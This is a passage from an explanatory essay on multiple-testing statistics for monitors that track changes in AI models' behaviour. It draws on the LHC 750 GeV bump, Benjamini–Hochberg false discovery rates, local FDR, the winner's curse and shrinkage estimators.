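Gross and Vitells describe their range as containing about 5.6 effectively independent regions. The trials factor is larger than 5.6 because the search also adjusts the mass within each region to best fit the bump. The trials factor grows with the height of the bump and reaches about 36 at a z-score of 5. Correcting by a fixed count of regions would therefore make strong results look more significant than they are.

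### The 750 GeV bump

In December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reported what looked like signs of a new particle. Two separate experiments there, ATLAS and CMS, had both detected more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV (roughly 800 times the mass of a proton). By August 2016, physicists had posted some 500 papers trying to explain the excess (Commissariat, 2016, *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*).

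Particle physicists give significance in standard deviations, or sigma, which work like z-scores but usually count only upward movements. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported a local significance of 3.9 sigma, a p-value of about 0.00005. To get the global significance, the physicists simulated many data sets with no new particle, searched each one over the same masses and widths, and kept its smallest p-value. Westfall–Young uses the same idea with shuffled data. The global significance was 2.1 sigma, a p-value of about 0.018, so the trials factor was several hundred.

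In *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2016) combined data from 2012 and 2015 and found an excess with a significance of 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 sigma globally. CMS used the crossing method, then corrected for the different widths and spins it had also tried. It called for more data.

The best argument for a real particle was that two experiments had found an excess in the same place. Once one experiment has found an excess at 750 GeV, the other needs little look-elsewhere correction there. But the ATLAS excess was strongest for a wide bump and fell to 2.9 sigma for a narrow one, while the CMS excess was strongest for a narrow bump. A second ATLAS search, for particles with a different spin, gave 3.8 sigma, but it added little evidence because its events included all those in the first search. Similarly, a second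 metric adds little when it is calculated from the same answers as the first.

The bump disappeared in the 2016 data. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) analyzed about four times as much new data as CMS had collected in 2015 and found no excess near 750 GeV. When the new data were added to those from 2015, the local significance fell from 2.9 to 0.8 sigma. The largest excess in the new data was at about 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma. A search always has a largest excess, even after an earlier one disappears. *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (2017) reports that ATLAS also found no significant deviation, using more than eleven times its 2015 data. In Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC*, the ATLAS spokesperson, Dave Charlton,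 said it was "a bit surprising" that the fluctuation had appeared in both instruments.

Real discoveries can remain significant after the correction. Grosso and colleagues give the example of the Higgs boson, where a trials factor of about 100 reduced ATLAS's result from a local significance of 5.9 sigma to a global significance of 5.1 sigma.

The 750 GeV case also shows how weak a 5% standard is. The ATLAS bump, with a global p-value of 0.018, would have met it. Physicists ask for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery, meaning that chance alone would produce a bump at least that large about 1 time in 3.5 million. Grosso and colleagues trace this convention to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several 4-sigma bumps and hundreds of 3-sigma ones every year.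 Rosenfeld considered anything weaker than about 5 sigma "only a call for a repeat of the experiment".

A behavior monitor probably shouldn't use the 5-sigma rule. In the running example, the threshold would be 20 points, and a real 10-point rise would reach it less than 1% of the time. But if a monitor runs a wave every two weeks and reports every headline with a global p-value below 5%, it should produce about one false headline a year even if no model ever changes.

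### What counts as everywhere

Rosenfeld corrected for a whole field's output, but the ATLAS figure of 2.1 sigma covers only one search. ATLAS and CMS run many other searches, any of which could have produced a bump. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) concludes that a "truly global" significance is hard or impossible to estimate thoroughly, but that readers should keep the extra trials factor in mind.

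Grosso and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of people. A graduate student might count only the range of one analysis, the head of a research program all the analyses in it, and the director of the laboratory every experiment on the site. The same 3-sigma bump can look interesting to the student and unremarkable to the director. A 14-point shift in the running example has the same problem:

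| What the scan includes | Tests | Global p-value of a 14-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| One combination, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05% |
| Everything about one model | 50 | 2% |
| The whole monitor | 400 | 17% |
| The whole monitor, plus three metrics that the team tried and dropped | 640 | 26% |
| Ten monitors of the same size | 4,000 | 84% |

(The table treats all the tests as independent.)

Dropped metrics belong in the count if they would have made the headline had they moved. The same applies to subgroups, such as answers in Chinese or prompts about one country, and to alternative time windows. A team that compares the latest wave with the previous one, last month's and last quarter's has up to three times as many chances to find something. The effective number is smaller because all three comparisons use the latest wave.

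Correcting for other teams' monitors is harder because no team can know everything that others track. It would also be odd for a result to become weaker whenever someone launches a new monitoring website. The usual convention in physics, which seems sensible here, is to correct for one's own search and state exactly what it covered. A journalist who picks the most striking result from ten monitors is running a larger search and should apply a larger correction.

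The Bonferroni bar rises slowly with the number of tests, from 15.3 points for 400 tests to 15.8 for 640 and 17.5 for 4,000. The choice among these three scopes therefore changes the result only for shifts between 15.3 and 17.5 points.

A more troublesome problem is that some relevant tests are never run. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) criticizes a claim of a new particle at about 151 GeV. The original paper used a trials factor of 5, but the critics calculated about 12. They add that a proper count should include every test the researchers would have run if the data had been different, which nobody can count without knowing the analysis plan.

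*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how this can happen to honest researchers. A researcher may run only one analysis, but if its details depend on the data, they could have run many others. Suppose an analyst notices that a model is refusing more questions about abortion, then decides to exclude empty replies, pool two similar prompt sets and start the comparison in March. Each choice is defensible, and the analyst performs a single test. But a different pattern in the data would have led to different choices, and a correction for 400 combinations doesn't account for the analyses that would have resulted.

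Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, adds that the forks can arise in preparing the data as well as in analyzing them. Even one choice can change a result substantially. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, replaced the curve ATLAS had used to describe ordinary photon pairs with a more flexible one, and the local significance of the fluctuation fell from 3.9 sigma to 2.

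### Writing the list first

A monitor can settle most of these questions by writing down its planned scan before each wave. The plan should name the models, prompt sets, metrics, subgroups, time windows, judge and rules for excluding answers. Anyone can then check the number of tests. CMS physicists similarly fixed the selection rules for their photon searches before they looked at the region where a particle might appear.

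The list doesn't have to fix every choice in advance, as long as a program makes the remaining ones. For example, a program might pick the time window that gives each model the largest shift. If it applies the same rule to every shuffled data set, the shuffled maxima will be inflated just as much as the real one, and the comparison stays fair. Large physics searches already work this way. Grosso and colleagues describe a search by the CDF experiment in the United States that scanned 5,036 mass distributions. Physicists calibrated it by running the full analysis on simulated data. This method doesn't work for choices that a person makes after seeing a chart, because nobody can repeat that person's judgment 10,000 times.

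Some of the most important changes in a model may be missing from the list because no one expected them. A monitor can still report such a change as a lead, without a p-value, and add it to the list for the next wave.

A list also lets a team make the test more sensitive to the changes it least wants to miss. The Bonferroni rule requires only that the thresholds add up to 5%, so they can differ. If a team divides half of the 5% among the ten combinations it cares about most, the bar for those ten falls from 15.3 points to 12.1, and a real 10-point rise in one of them clears it about 30% of the time instead of 9%. The bar for the other 390 rises only to 16.0. The team has to choose the ten before it sees the wave's data.

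## Limiting the share of false alarms in a list

Bonferroni's rule limits the chance of even one false alarm. That suits a headline, which is either right or wrong. But many monitors also publish a list of changes, and a list of thirty with two false alarms can still be useful. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the share of false alarms instead. If a monitor reports R changes and V of them are false alarms, that share is V/R, or zero if the monitor reports nothing. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average of this share over many repetitions of the wave.

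An FDR of 10% is an average across lists, so four lists could have no mistakes and a fifth could be half wrong. If no model has changed, every reported change is false. The false share is then zero for an empty list and 100% for any other, so the FDR equals the chance of reporting anything. Under these conditions, a monitor with a 10% target and a wave every two weeks would publish two or three entirely false lists a year. The FDR is more lenient than Bonferroni only when some changes are real, because each false alarm is then a smaller share of the list.

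### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a simple way to keep the FDR below a target q when there are m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with q/m, the second with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the order that is no larger than its threshold. Report that one and all the smaller ones.

Here are ten invented p-values with a target of 10%, so the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01:

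| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Estimated false share if the list stops here | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 2% | yes |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 11.5% | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | 9.3% | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 11.3% | no |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 22% | no |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 40% | no |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 54% | no |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 69% | no |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 79% | no |
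| 10 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 94% | no |

The third p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the procedure reports three changes. The second misses its own threshold but is included because the third meets its threshold. An uncorrected 5% test would report four changes, and Bonferroni at 10% would report one.

The fourth column shows why the procedure works. With a cutoff of 0.028, ten unchanged combinations would produce 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false alarms on average. The list has three entries, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.28/3, or 9.3%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure always picks the longest list for which this estimate stays within the target.

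That isn't yet a proof, because the procedure chooses the cutoff after seeing the data. For independent tests, a short argument fills the gap. Take one unchanged combination and hold all the other p-values fixed. If its p-value were zero, it would certainly be on the list, which would then have some length r. With its actual p-value, it gets on the list only if that p-value is at most rq/m, and the list again has length r. The chance of this is rq/m, and the false alarm would add 1/r to the false share. Multiplying the two gives q/m, whatever r is. Adding up over the m₀ unchanged combinations gives

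FDR = (m₀/m) × q

In the running example with 20 real changes, m₀/m is 380/400, so a 10% target gives an actual FDR of 9.5%.

### What it finds among 400 combinations

Suppose again that 20 of the 400 combinations really rose by 10 points and that the standard error is 4 points. On average, the different rules give these results:

| Rule | Typical bar | Changes reported | False alarms | Real changes found |
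|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test, uncorrected | 7.8 points | 33 | 19 | 14 of 20 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 20% | 11 points | about 10 | 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 13 points | 5 or 6 | less than 1 | 5 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 15.3 points | 2 | 0.05 | 2 |

With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg removes nearly all the false alarms and finds more than twice as many of the 20 real changes as Bonferroni, but it still misses 15.

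With so many misses, the list isn't very repeatable. If a second team ran the same wave with fresh answers, its list would be about as long, but the two lists would typically share only one real change. Disagreement between two monitors is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes the same problem in a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. About 422 genes seemed to differ between the groups, but only 51 stood out clearly enough to report. Efron expected a repeat of the study to give a list of similar length that barely overlapped with the first.

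Measuring more precisely helps more than allowing a larger share of false alarms. If pairing the prompts cuts the standard error from 4 points to 3, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target finds about 13 of the 20 real changes, with one or two false alarms. Raising the target to 20% without improving the measurements finds only seven or eight real changes.

The procedure is less reassuring when real changes are rare. If only one combination really rose by 10 points, the monitor would report something in about one wave in five, and on average nearly half of the changes it reported in those waves would be false. The FDR is still 10% because the waves with no report count as zero in the average, but a reader only sees the waves with a report. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the false share among those waves alone, but no procedure can do that, because every reported change is false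 when nothing has changed.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a paper on A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product, objects to FDR control for similar reasons. It cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects, which estimated that about 70% were truly zero and that 18 to 25% of significant results at the 5% level were false. It argues that when most effects are zero, too many of the extra findings from an FDR procedure will be false. In the running example, roughly 15% of the entries that Benjamini–Hochberg adds to Bonferroni's list are false, compared with under 3% of Bonferroni's own. But the overall FDR stays within its target no matter how many effects are zero, so the choice between the two methods depends on whether the extra true findings are worth the extra false ones.

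### When shifts are correlated

The proof above assumed independent tests, but Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a large p-value for one unchanged combination must never make small p-values elsewhere more likely. This condition holds, for example, for tests that look only for rises, if their noise follows a bell curve and has no negative correlations. A monitor usually looks for both rises and falls, so the proof doesn't cover it.

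Many statisticians nevertheless believed for about twenty years that the procedure worked for two-sided tests with bell-curve noise and any correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found after about 90 minutes of reasoning. In the counterexample, a shared source of noise pushes the unchanged measurements one way and the changed ones the other, and the FDR exceeds 1.04% when the target is 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that the worst-case FDR is at least 12.1% when the target is 10%.

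The *Benjamini–Yekutieli* correction gives a guarantee that holds under any dependence between tests. It divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 400 tests the sum is 6.57, so a 10% target becomes 1.5%. In the running example, the corrected procedure would find fewer than two of the 20 real changes, about as many as Bonferroni. That is a large loss of power to protect against violations that seem to be small in practice. *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (2026) develops intermediate procedures that provably work for two-sided tests under a broader kind of positive dependence.

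Correlation between tests affects the share of false alarms in individual lists more than the average share. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them with no real effect, and used a 10% target. The false share averaged 9% with or without correlation, but it typically varied from list to list by about 1 percentage point when tests were independent and about 5 points when correlations were around 0.1. Correlated false alarms tend to occur together, so a monitor may publish several lists with few false alarms and then one with many.

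None of these results helps when the p-values are wrong. If an updated judge made all 400 rates appear to rise by 5 points, as in the earlier example, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would report about 30 changes, all of them false.

### Estimating how many combinations changed

Because the actual FDR is (m₀/m) × q, the procedure is stricter than it needs to be when many combinations have changed. The statistician John Storey suggested estimating the unchanged share, m₀/m, and dividing the target by it. The estimate relies on the fact that p-values from unchanged combinations spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those from real changes are mostly small. Large p-values therefore come almost entirely from unchanged combinations. *Bon-EV* gives the formula as

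estimated unchanged share = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

where λ is a cutoff such as 0.5. In the running example with 20 real changes, about 191 of the 400 p-values should exceed 0.5, which gives 191/200, or about 95%. Dividing the 10% target by 0.95 raises it only to 10.5%. The estimate also has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can't distinguish 20 real changes from none.

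The method is more useful after a major update. If 200 of the 400 combinations had really risen by 10 points, the estimate would be about 53% and the target would rise to nearly 19%. The monitor would then find about 155 of the real changes instead of 130, but it would also raise about 16 false alarms instead of 7.

Storey's method can also make the test stricter, because its estimate sometimes exceeds 100%. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) offers an alternative, *closed BH*, which never reports fewer changes than the original BH procedure and works under the same positive dependence. The gain is again largest when many effects are real. On 4,919 genes with a 10% target, closed BH reported 1,856 genes, compared with 1,728 for the original.

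### One list or several

A monitor can run the procedure once on everything or separately for each model or metric, and the choice can greatly change which results it flags. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) discusses brain scans of six dyslexic children and six other children, compared at 15,443 locations. A single analysis with a 10% target found 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of each half found 281 in the front and none in the back. The combined analysis was too strict for the front and too lenient for the back.

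Suppose that the 20 real changes in the running example all belong to one of the eight models, which has just been updated. Analyzing that model's 50 combinations separately at 10% finds about 12 of the real changes, compared with five when the monitor analyzes all 400 together. The method is the same, but the bar for flagging a change can be much lower when 20 of 50 combinations have really changed than when 20 of 400 have.

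Each of the seven unchanged models also gets its own list, which has a 10% chance of containing at least one entry. The chance that at least one of these seven lists contains a false change is therefore about 52%. Across all eight lists, the false share stays near 10% because the updated model contributes many true entries. But someone who follows only one of the unchanged models doesn't see those entries.

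Analyzing groups separately can also show that a whole group has shifted. In the brain scans, the scores in one band of 1,956 locations were all shifted upward, either by a real difference or by the scanner. When Efron compared each location with the rest of its band, none stood out. If one metric rises by 5 points for every model, the monitor should investigate that metric and its judge before reporting the few models that rose the most. The team has to choose the groups before it sees the data.

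### The chance that one particular shift is noise

A headline usually concerns a single shift, but the FDR describes a whole list. As *MultipleTesting.com* explains for genetic markers, the FDR can't show how reliable a particular finding is. Neither can the *q-value*, which is the lowest FDR target at which a result would make the list, although software often prints one beside each result. In the ten-row example above, the second and third entries both have q-values of 9.3%, but that figure is an estimate for the list of three, and the strong first entry helps to keep it low.

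The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that a shift of exactly this size is noise:

local FDR(z) = π₀ × f₀(z) / f(z)

Here π₀ is the share of combinations that didn't change, f₀(z) is how common a z-score of z is among the unchanged ones, and f(z) is how common it is among all combinations. In the running example, it depends heavily on how many changes are real:

| Size of the shift, up or down | Local FDR with 20 real changes | Local FDR with one real change |
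|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 85% | 99% |
| 10 points | 63% | 97% |
| 12 points | 32% | 91% |
| 14 points | 12% | 74% |
| 16 points | 4% | 45% |

(The previous section's figures for a top shift of 14 points, 10% and 71%, are slightly lower because they also use the fact that nothing else moved more.)

With 20 real changes, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% flags shifts of about 13 points or more. A shift just over that threshold has about a 20% chance of being noise, twice the average for the list, while a 16-point shift has only a 4% chance. The gap between the weakest entry and the average can be larger. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) repeated Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations with a 5% target in *The edge of discovery* and found that in some settings the weakest entry on the list was false more than 30% of the time.

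Soloff and colleagues also connect the local FDR to the harm mistakes do. If a false alarm does four times as much harm as a true report does good, a monitor should publish a shift only when its local FDR is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Efron uses the same 20% cutoff for genes, which he admits is subjective. In the running example, a shift needs to be about 13 points to meet this cutoff if there are 20 real changes, and about 18 points if there is one.

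The weakness of the local FDR is that it has to be estimated. Efron does this with the prostate data, where 17 genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3. Chance alone would have produced about 2.7, so roughly 16% of them (2.7/17) were probably noise. A smoothed estimate gave 24%. A monitor with 400 combinations would rarely have more than one or two shifts in such a narrow range. It could pool many past waves, but quiet waves and waves after a major release have very different shares of real changes, so this would make unannounced changes look too credible.

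Soloff and colleagues' own method avoids estimating the whole curve. It subtracts ℓ/m from the smallest p-value, 2ℓ/m from the second smallest, and so on, then ends the list at the p-value with the lowest result. If no result is below zero, it reports nothing. For independent tests, the chance that the last entry is a false alarm is at most ℓ. With the ten p-values above, ℓ = 10% gives a list of one and ℓ = 20% gives a list of four.

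Outside knowledge can also change the local FDR for a particular shift. In Efron's example, a gene has a local FDR of 40% in a study where 90% of genes are unaffected. If researchers had good reason beforehand to give that gene a 50% chance of being affected, its local FDR would fall to about 7%. An announced update can likewise give researchers a reason to expect a shift in a model's behavior. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) shows that the local FDR can also describe how often tests with a given result are null. This interpretation requires no prior beliefs and makes sense even though each shift either happened or didn't.

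A monitor can use both rates. In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the gene paper, Efron endorses a suggestion to use the FDR to select a list and the local FDR to show how certain each entry is.

### Two ways to lose the guarantee

When a journalist picks an item from a list with a 10% FDR, that item can have much less than a 90% chance of being real. The 90% figure applies to an item picked at random from a typical long list, but journalists pick the most newsworthy one. Suppose again that all 20 real changes belong to a model with an announced update. Of the 380 unchanged combinations, 350 belong to the other seven models, so most false alarms will involve those models. An unannounced change in one of them would be the most newsworthy item on the list, but it would always be a false alarm because none of those models changed.

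Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, warn that a subset chosen from an FDR-controlled list can have an FDR above the target. A Bonferroni list doesn't have this problem, because if the whole list has at most a 5% chance of containing any false alarm, so does every part of it. Goeman and Solari propose a more flexible method, in which the user picks any set of results and a program calculates the largest number that could plausibly be false. These limits hold for all sets at once, so the user can look at the data before choosing. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, illustrate this with a cancer drug study of ten patient characteristics. No characteristic passed Bonferroni at 5%, but the method gave 95% confidence that at least one of the top three differences was real.

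The guarantee can also be of little use when a monitor adds changes that everyone already knows about. Suppose that none of the 400 combinations changed, but a company has announced that its model now writes longer answers, and the monitor adds 40 measures of answer length that are certain to move. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% reports about 44 changes, of which 40 are the obvious ones and about four are false alarms. The false share is about 9%, which is within the 10% limit. But the obvious changes lower the threshold for everything else to about 10 points, and a reader who skips them sees only false alarms. Without the 40 extra measures, the monitor would have reported nothing in nine waves out of ten.

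This can happen without any intent to mislead. Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons. The most important finding, a lower death rate, had a p-value of 0.0095. It failed Bonferroni's 5% threshold of 0.0033 but passed the new procedure, where its threshold was 0.013 because it had the fourth-smallest p-value. The three smaller p-values were for allergic reactions and bleeding. Without those three comparisons, no finding would have passed, although the evidence about deaths would have been the same. A monitor can avoid the problem by putting the changes it expects in a separate group before running the test.

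### The case for not correcting

Some researchers think that exploratory work shouldn't correct for multiple tests. In the best-known argument for this view, *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990) points out that any correction that reduces false alarms also causes researchers to miss more real effects. He also rejects the assumption behind routine corrections, that chance is the default explanation for what researchers observe. He argues that science assumes nature follows regular laws, so unexpected patterns deserve investigation, and that researchers shouldn't be so afraid of false leads that they miss important findings. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, similarly argue that hypothesis tests are seldom needed in the first place.

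Frane replies to Rothman that Bonferroni and many similar methods limit false alarms even when only some of the effects are zero, so they don't assume that chance explains everything. Assuming no change is also more realistic when monitoring a model than in epidemiology. Two groups of people probably always differ at least slightly, but a model with the same weights, settings and software in two waves has exactly the same underlying behavior. Many of the 400 differences may really be zero.

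Pawitan and Sjölander take a middle position. They agree that the right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and that fields with few leads often do without formal corrections. Genetics adopted formal corrections after years of studies that tested one promising gene at a time and produced few findings that other teams could repeat. Researchers who scan the whole genome now generally accept a p-value threshold of 0.00000005, even though it misses many real effects. Pawitan and Sjölander also distinguish between scientists, who can treat a finding as provisional, and the public, which may lack the patience to do so and doesn't like being misled.

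Rothman's argument is therefore strongest for the monitor's internal work. In the running example, the uncorrected list of 33 shifts contains 14 of the 20 real changes, and asking those questions again would take at most 6,600 answers, compared with 16,000 for a full wave. The 19 false leads waste some queries but do little other harm. A public list needs a correction, because its readers can't rerun the questions and would take all 33 shifts as findings. Publishing the results for all 400 combinations, without ranking them, would be closer to the plain description that Savitz and Olshan defend, but a reader who sorted the table by size would again be selecting the largest shifts.

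## Correcting the size of a flagged change

A real change can be much smaller than it looked in the wave that revealed it. In the running example, which has 20 real rises of 10 points, the largest observed shift averages about 17.5 points.

This is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions. If several oil companies bid for the same tract and each misjudges its value a little, the company that overestimates it the most tends to win, and then finds less oil than it paid for.

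A significance test has the same effect as a ranking, because only large measurements pass it:

| Test a shift has to pass | Typical bar | Average measured size of the real 10-point rises that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 points |
| 5% test, uncorrected | 7.8 points | 12.0 points |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 13 points | 15.3 points |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 15.3 points | 17.2 points |

Stricter tests prevent more false alarms, but they make the exaggeration worse. A true 10-point rise can pass Bonferroni only if chance inflates the measured rise by more than half. More precise measurement helps with both problems. With a standard error of 2 points instead of 4, the true 10-point rises that pass Bonferroni have an average measured rise of 10.5 points.

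An exaggerated shift can also mislead readers a second time, when the next measurement falls back toward the true rate. Suppose a refusal rate really rises from 20% to 30%, but the monitor measures a rise of 17.5 points. On average, half of the extra 7.5 points comes from a low reading in the first wave and half from a high reading in the second. If the true rate stays at 30%, the third wave will typically show a fall of nearly 4 points, and a reader may conclude that the company has partly reversed the change.

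### Shrinkage

To correct the exaggeration, an analyst needs some idea of how large real changes usually are. Suppose that real changes across the 400 combinations follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of τ, and that measurement adds an error with a standard error of σ. If the monitor observes a shift d, the probability that the real change is θ is proportional to

exp(−θ²/2τ²) × exp(−(d − θ)²/2σ²)

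The first factor is small when the real change would have to be unusually large, and the second is small when the measurement error would have to be. Their product peaks where θ/τ² = (d − θ)/σ², which gives

best estimate = τ²/(τ² + σ²) × d

With τ = 2 and σ = 4, the fraction is 4/20, so the analyst multiplies every observed shift by one fifth, which reduces a shift of 12.5 points to 2.5 points. The real change has a 95% chance of being between −1 and 6 points.

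The analyst can estimate τ from the monitor's own data, which is called *empirical Bayes*. The variance of the observed shifts should be τ² + σ², so if it is 20 and the standard error is 4 points, measurement error accounts for 16 and real changes for the other 4. The standard error must be accurate for this to work. If nothing has changed but the true standard error is 4.9 points instead of 4, the observed variance will be about 24. The analyst will attribute the extra 8 to real changes and keep a third of every shift, so a 12.5-point shift caused by noise will be reported as a real change of about 4 points.

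Shrinkage can change which combination is reported as having the largest shift, but only when the combinations' standard errors differ. If τ is 5 points, a 16-point shift with a standard error of 8 shrinks to 4.5 points, while a 12-point shift with a standard error of 4 shrinks only to 7.3. Sorting by raw size favors combinations with the fewest answers because their standard errors tend to be larger.

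Shrinkage can improve accuracy even when real changes don't follow a bell curve. In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinking a set of three or more independent measurements gives a smaller total squared error, on average, than using them as they are. This holds whatever the true values are, provided that the measurement errors follow a bell curve of known width. For k measurements, the *James–Stein* rule multiplies each by

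1 − (k − 2)σ²/Σd²

For 400 shifts with a variance of 20, this is again about a fifth.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris popularized the result using 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. They moved each average about 80% of the way toward the group's average. The shrunken averages predicted the rest of the season with less than a third of the raw averages' total squared error. However, shrinkage didn't improve the prediction for the top hitter, Roberto Clemente. He started at .400 and batted .346 afterward, while his shrunken average was about .290. The James–Stein guarantee applies to the total error, so it doesn't guarantee a better estimate for the most unusual member of the group, which is the one a monitor highlights.

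### How the assumed mix of changes matters

The assumed distribution of real changes is called the *prior*. A bell-curve prior implies that most combinations change slightly and almost none change a lot. For a monitor, it is often more plausible that most combinations don't change at all and a few change substantially. Suppose 95% of combinations are unchanged, and the real changes in the other 5% have a standard deviation of 10 points.

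The best estimate is then the probability that the combination really changed (one minus the local false discovery rate from the previous section) multiplied by the estimated shift for a changed combination, which is 100/116 of the observed shift.

| Observed shift | Estimate if all changes follow one bell curve (τ = 2) | Chance of noise if 95% are unchanged | Estimate if 95% are unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
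| 8 points | 1.6 | 90% | 0.7 |
| 10 points | 2.0 | 78% | 1.9 |
| 12.5 points | 2.5 | 43% | 6.1 |
| 14 points | 2.8 | 21% | 9.6 |
| 16 points | 3.2 | 5% | 13.1 |
| 20 points | 4.0 | 0.1% | 17.2 |

The two priors imply a similar amount of real change overall, with variances of 4 and 5. They give fairly similar estimates for shifts of up to 10 points, but for a 16-point shift one estimate is four times the other. The variance of the observed shifts therefore isn't enough to choose between them.

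The 6.1-point estimate for a 12.5-point shift is an average of two possibilities. The change is probably either zero or about 11 points, so a monitor would do better to report the 43% chance that the shift is noise and its likely size if it is real.

*Tweedie's formula*, which Efron popularized in a 2011 paper on selection bias, avoids choosing a prior:

best estimate = d + σ² × (slope of log f at d)

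Here f(d) is how common a shift of size d is among all the observed shifts. Large shifts are usually rarer than small ones, so the slope of log f is negative for a rise and the formula lowers the estimate. The faster shifts become rare as they get larger, the more the formula lowers it. If nothing has changed, the observed shifts are pure noise, f is a bell curve, the slope of log f is −d/σ², and every estimate is exactly zero.

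In Efron's prostate cancer study, the gene with the largest z-score, 5.29, had an estimated true value of about 4.1. A monitor has too few large shifts to estimate the slope well in that range, where it matters most, so in practice it has to assume a shape for the prior or use one from past waves.

### Rare large changes

Suppose that one combination really changes by 30 points and the other 399 don't change at all. The shift is 7.5 standard errors, so the change is beyond doubt. But it adds only about 2.25 to the variance of the 400 shifts, so an analyst who uses the bell-curve formula will keep 12% of each shift and report a change of less than 4 points. The total squared error still falls by almost 90%, because the estimates for the 399 unchanged combinations are much closer to zero. The formula is still a very bad choice for a monitor that looks for sudden failures, because it hides most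 of the one real change.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to reduce this danger in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They work at Meta, which runs thousands of A/B tests and overestimates the benefits of the product changes it launches because it picks the ones that appear to do best. Their method, *hybrid shrinkage*, gives each experiment its own prior variance, in effect replacing τ² in the formula with (d² + τ²)/4. An extreme result then gets a wide prior and barely shrinks, so the 30-point change becomes 28 points.

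The researchers tested this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12% less average error than the raw results did, and hybrid shrinkage with 21% less. An earlier paper with the same title, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), also reports that the 90% intervals were right 92% of the time for the raw results and 91% of the time for both kinds of shrinkage. Since the raw intervals were already accurate, selection was probably mild in these experiments.

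Reporting the largest of 400 shifts is a much more severe form of selection, and hybrid shrinkage is too weak to correct for it. It subtracts 4σ²d/(d² + τ² + 4σ²), which is never more than one standard error. When nothing has changed, the largest shift is typically 12.5 points, and hybrid shrinkage would still report it as a change of about 9 points. The method treats a large shift as evidence that large changes are common, so it shrinks large shifts less, even when they are due to chance.

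The prior with 95% unchanged handles both cases better. It reduces the 30-point change to about 26 points and the 12.5-point shift to about 6. But its estimates depend on the assumed 95%, and the monitor can't measure that share accurately in a single wave.

### Can shrinkage replace corrections?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that a good enough model makes corrections like Bonferroni unnecessary. Those corrections leave each estimate unchanged but require stronger evidence to call it significant. A *multilevel model* estimates the spread of real effects along with the effects themselves, and moves the estimates closer together. Gelman et al. rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms than about getting an effect's direction wrong or exaggerating its size. This shrinkage of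 the estimates toward each other reduces both errors.

It also sets a bar of its own. With the bell-curve prior, the 95% interval around the shrunken estimate excludes zero only when

|d| > 1.96σ × √(1 + σ²/τ²)

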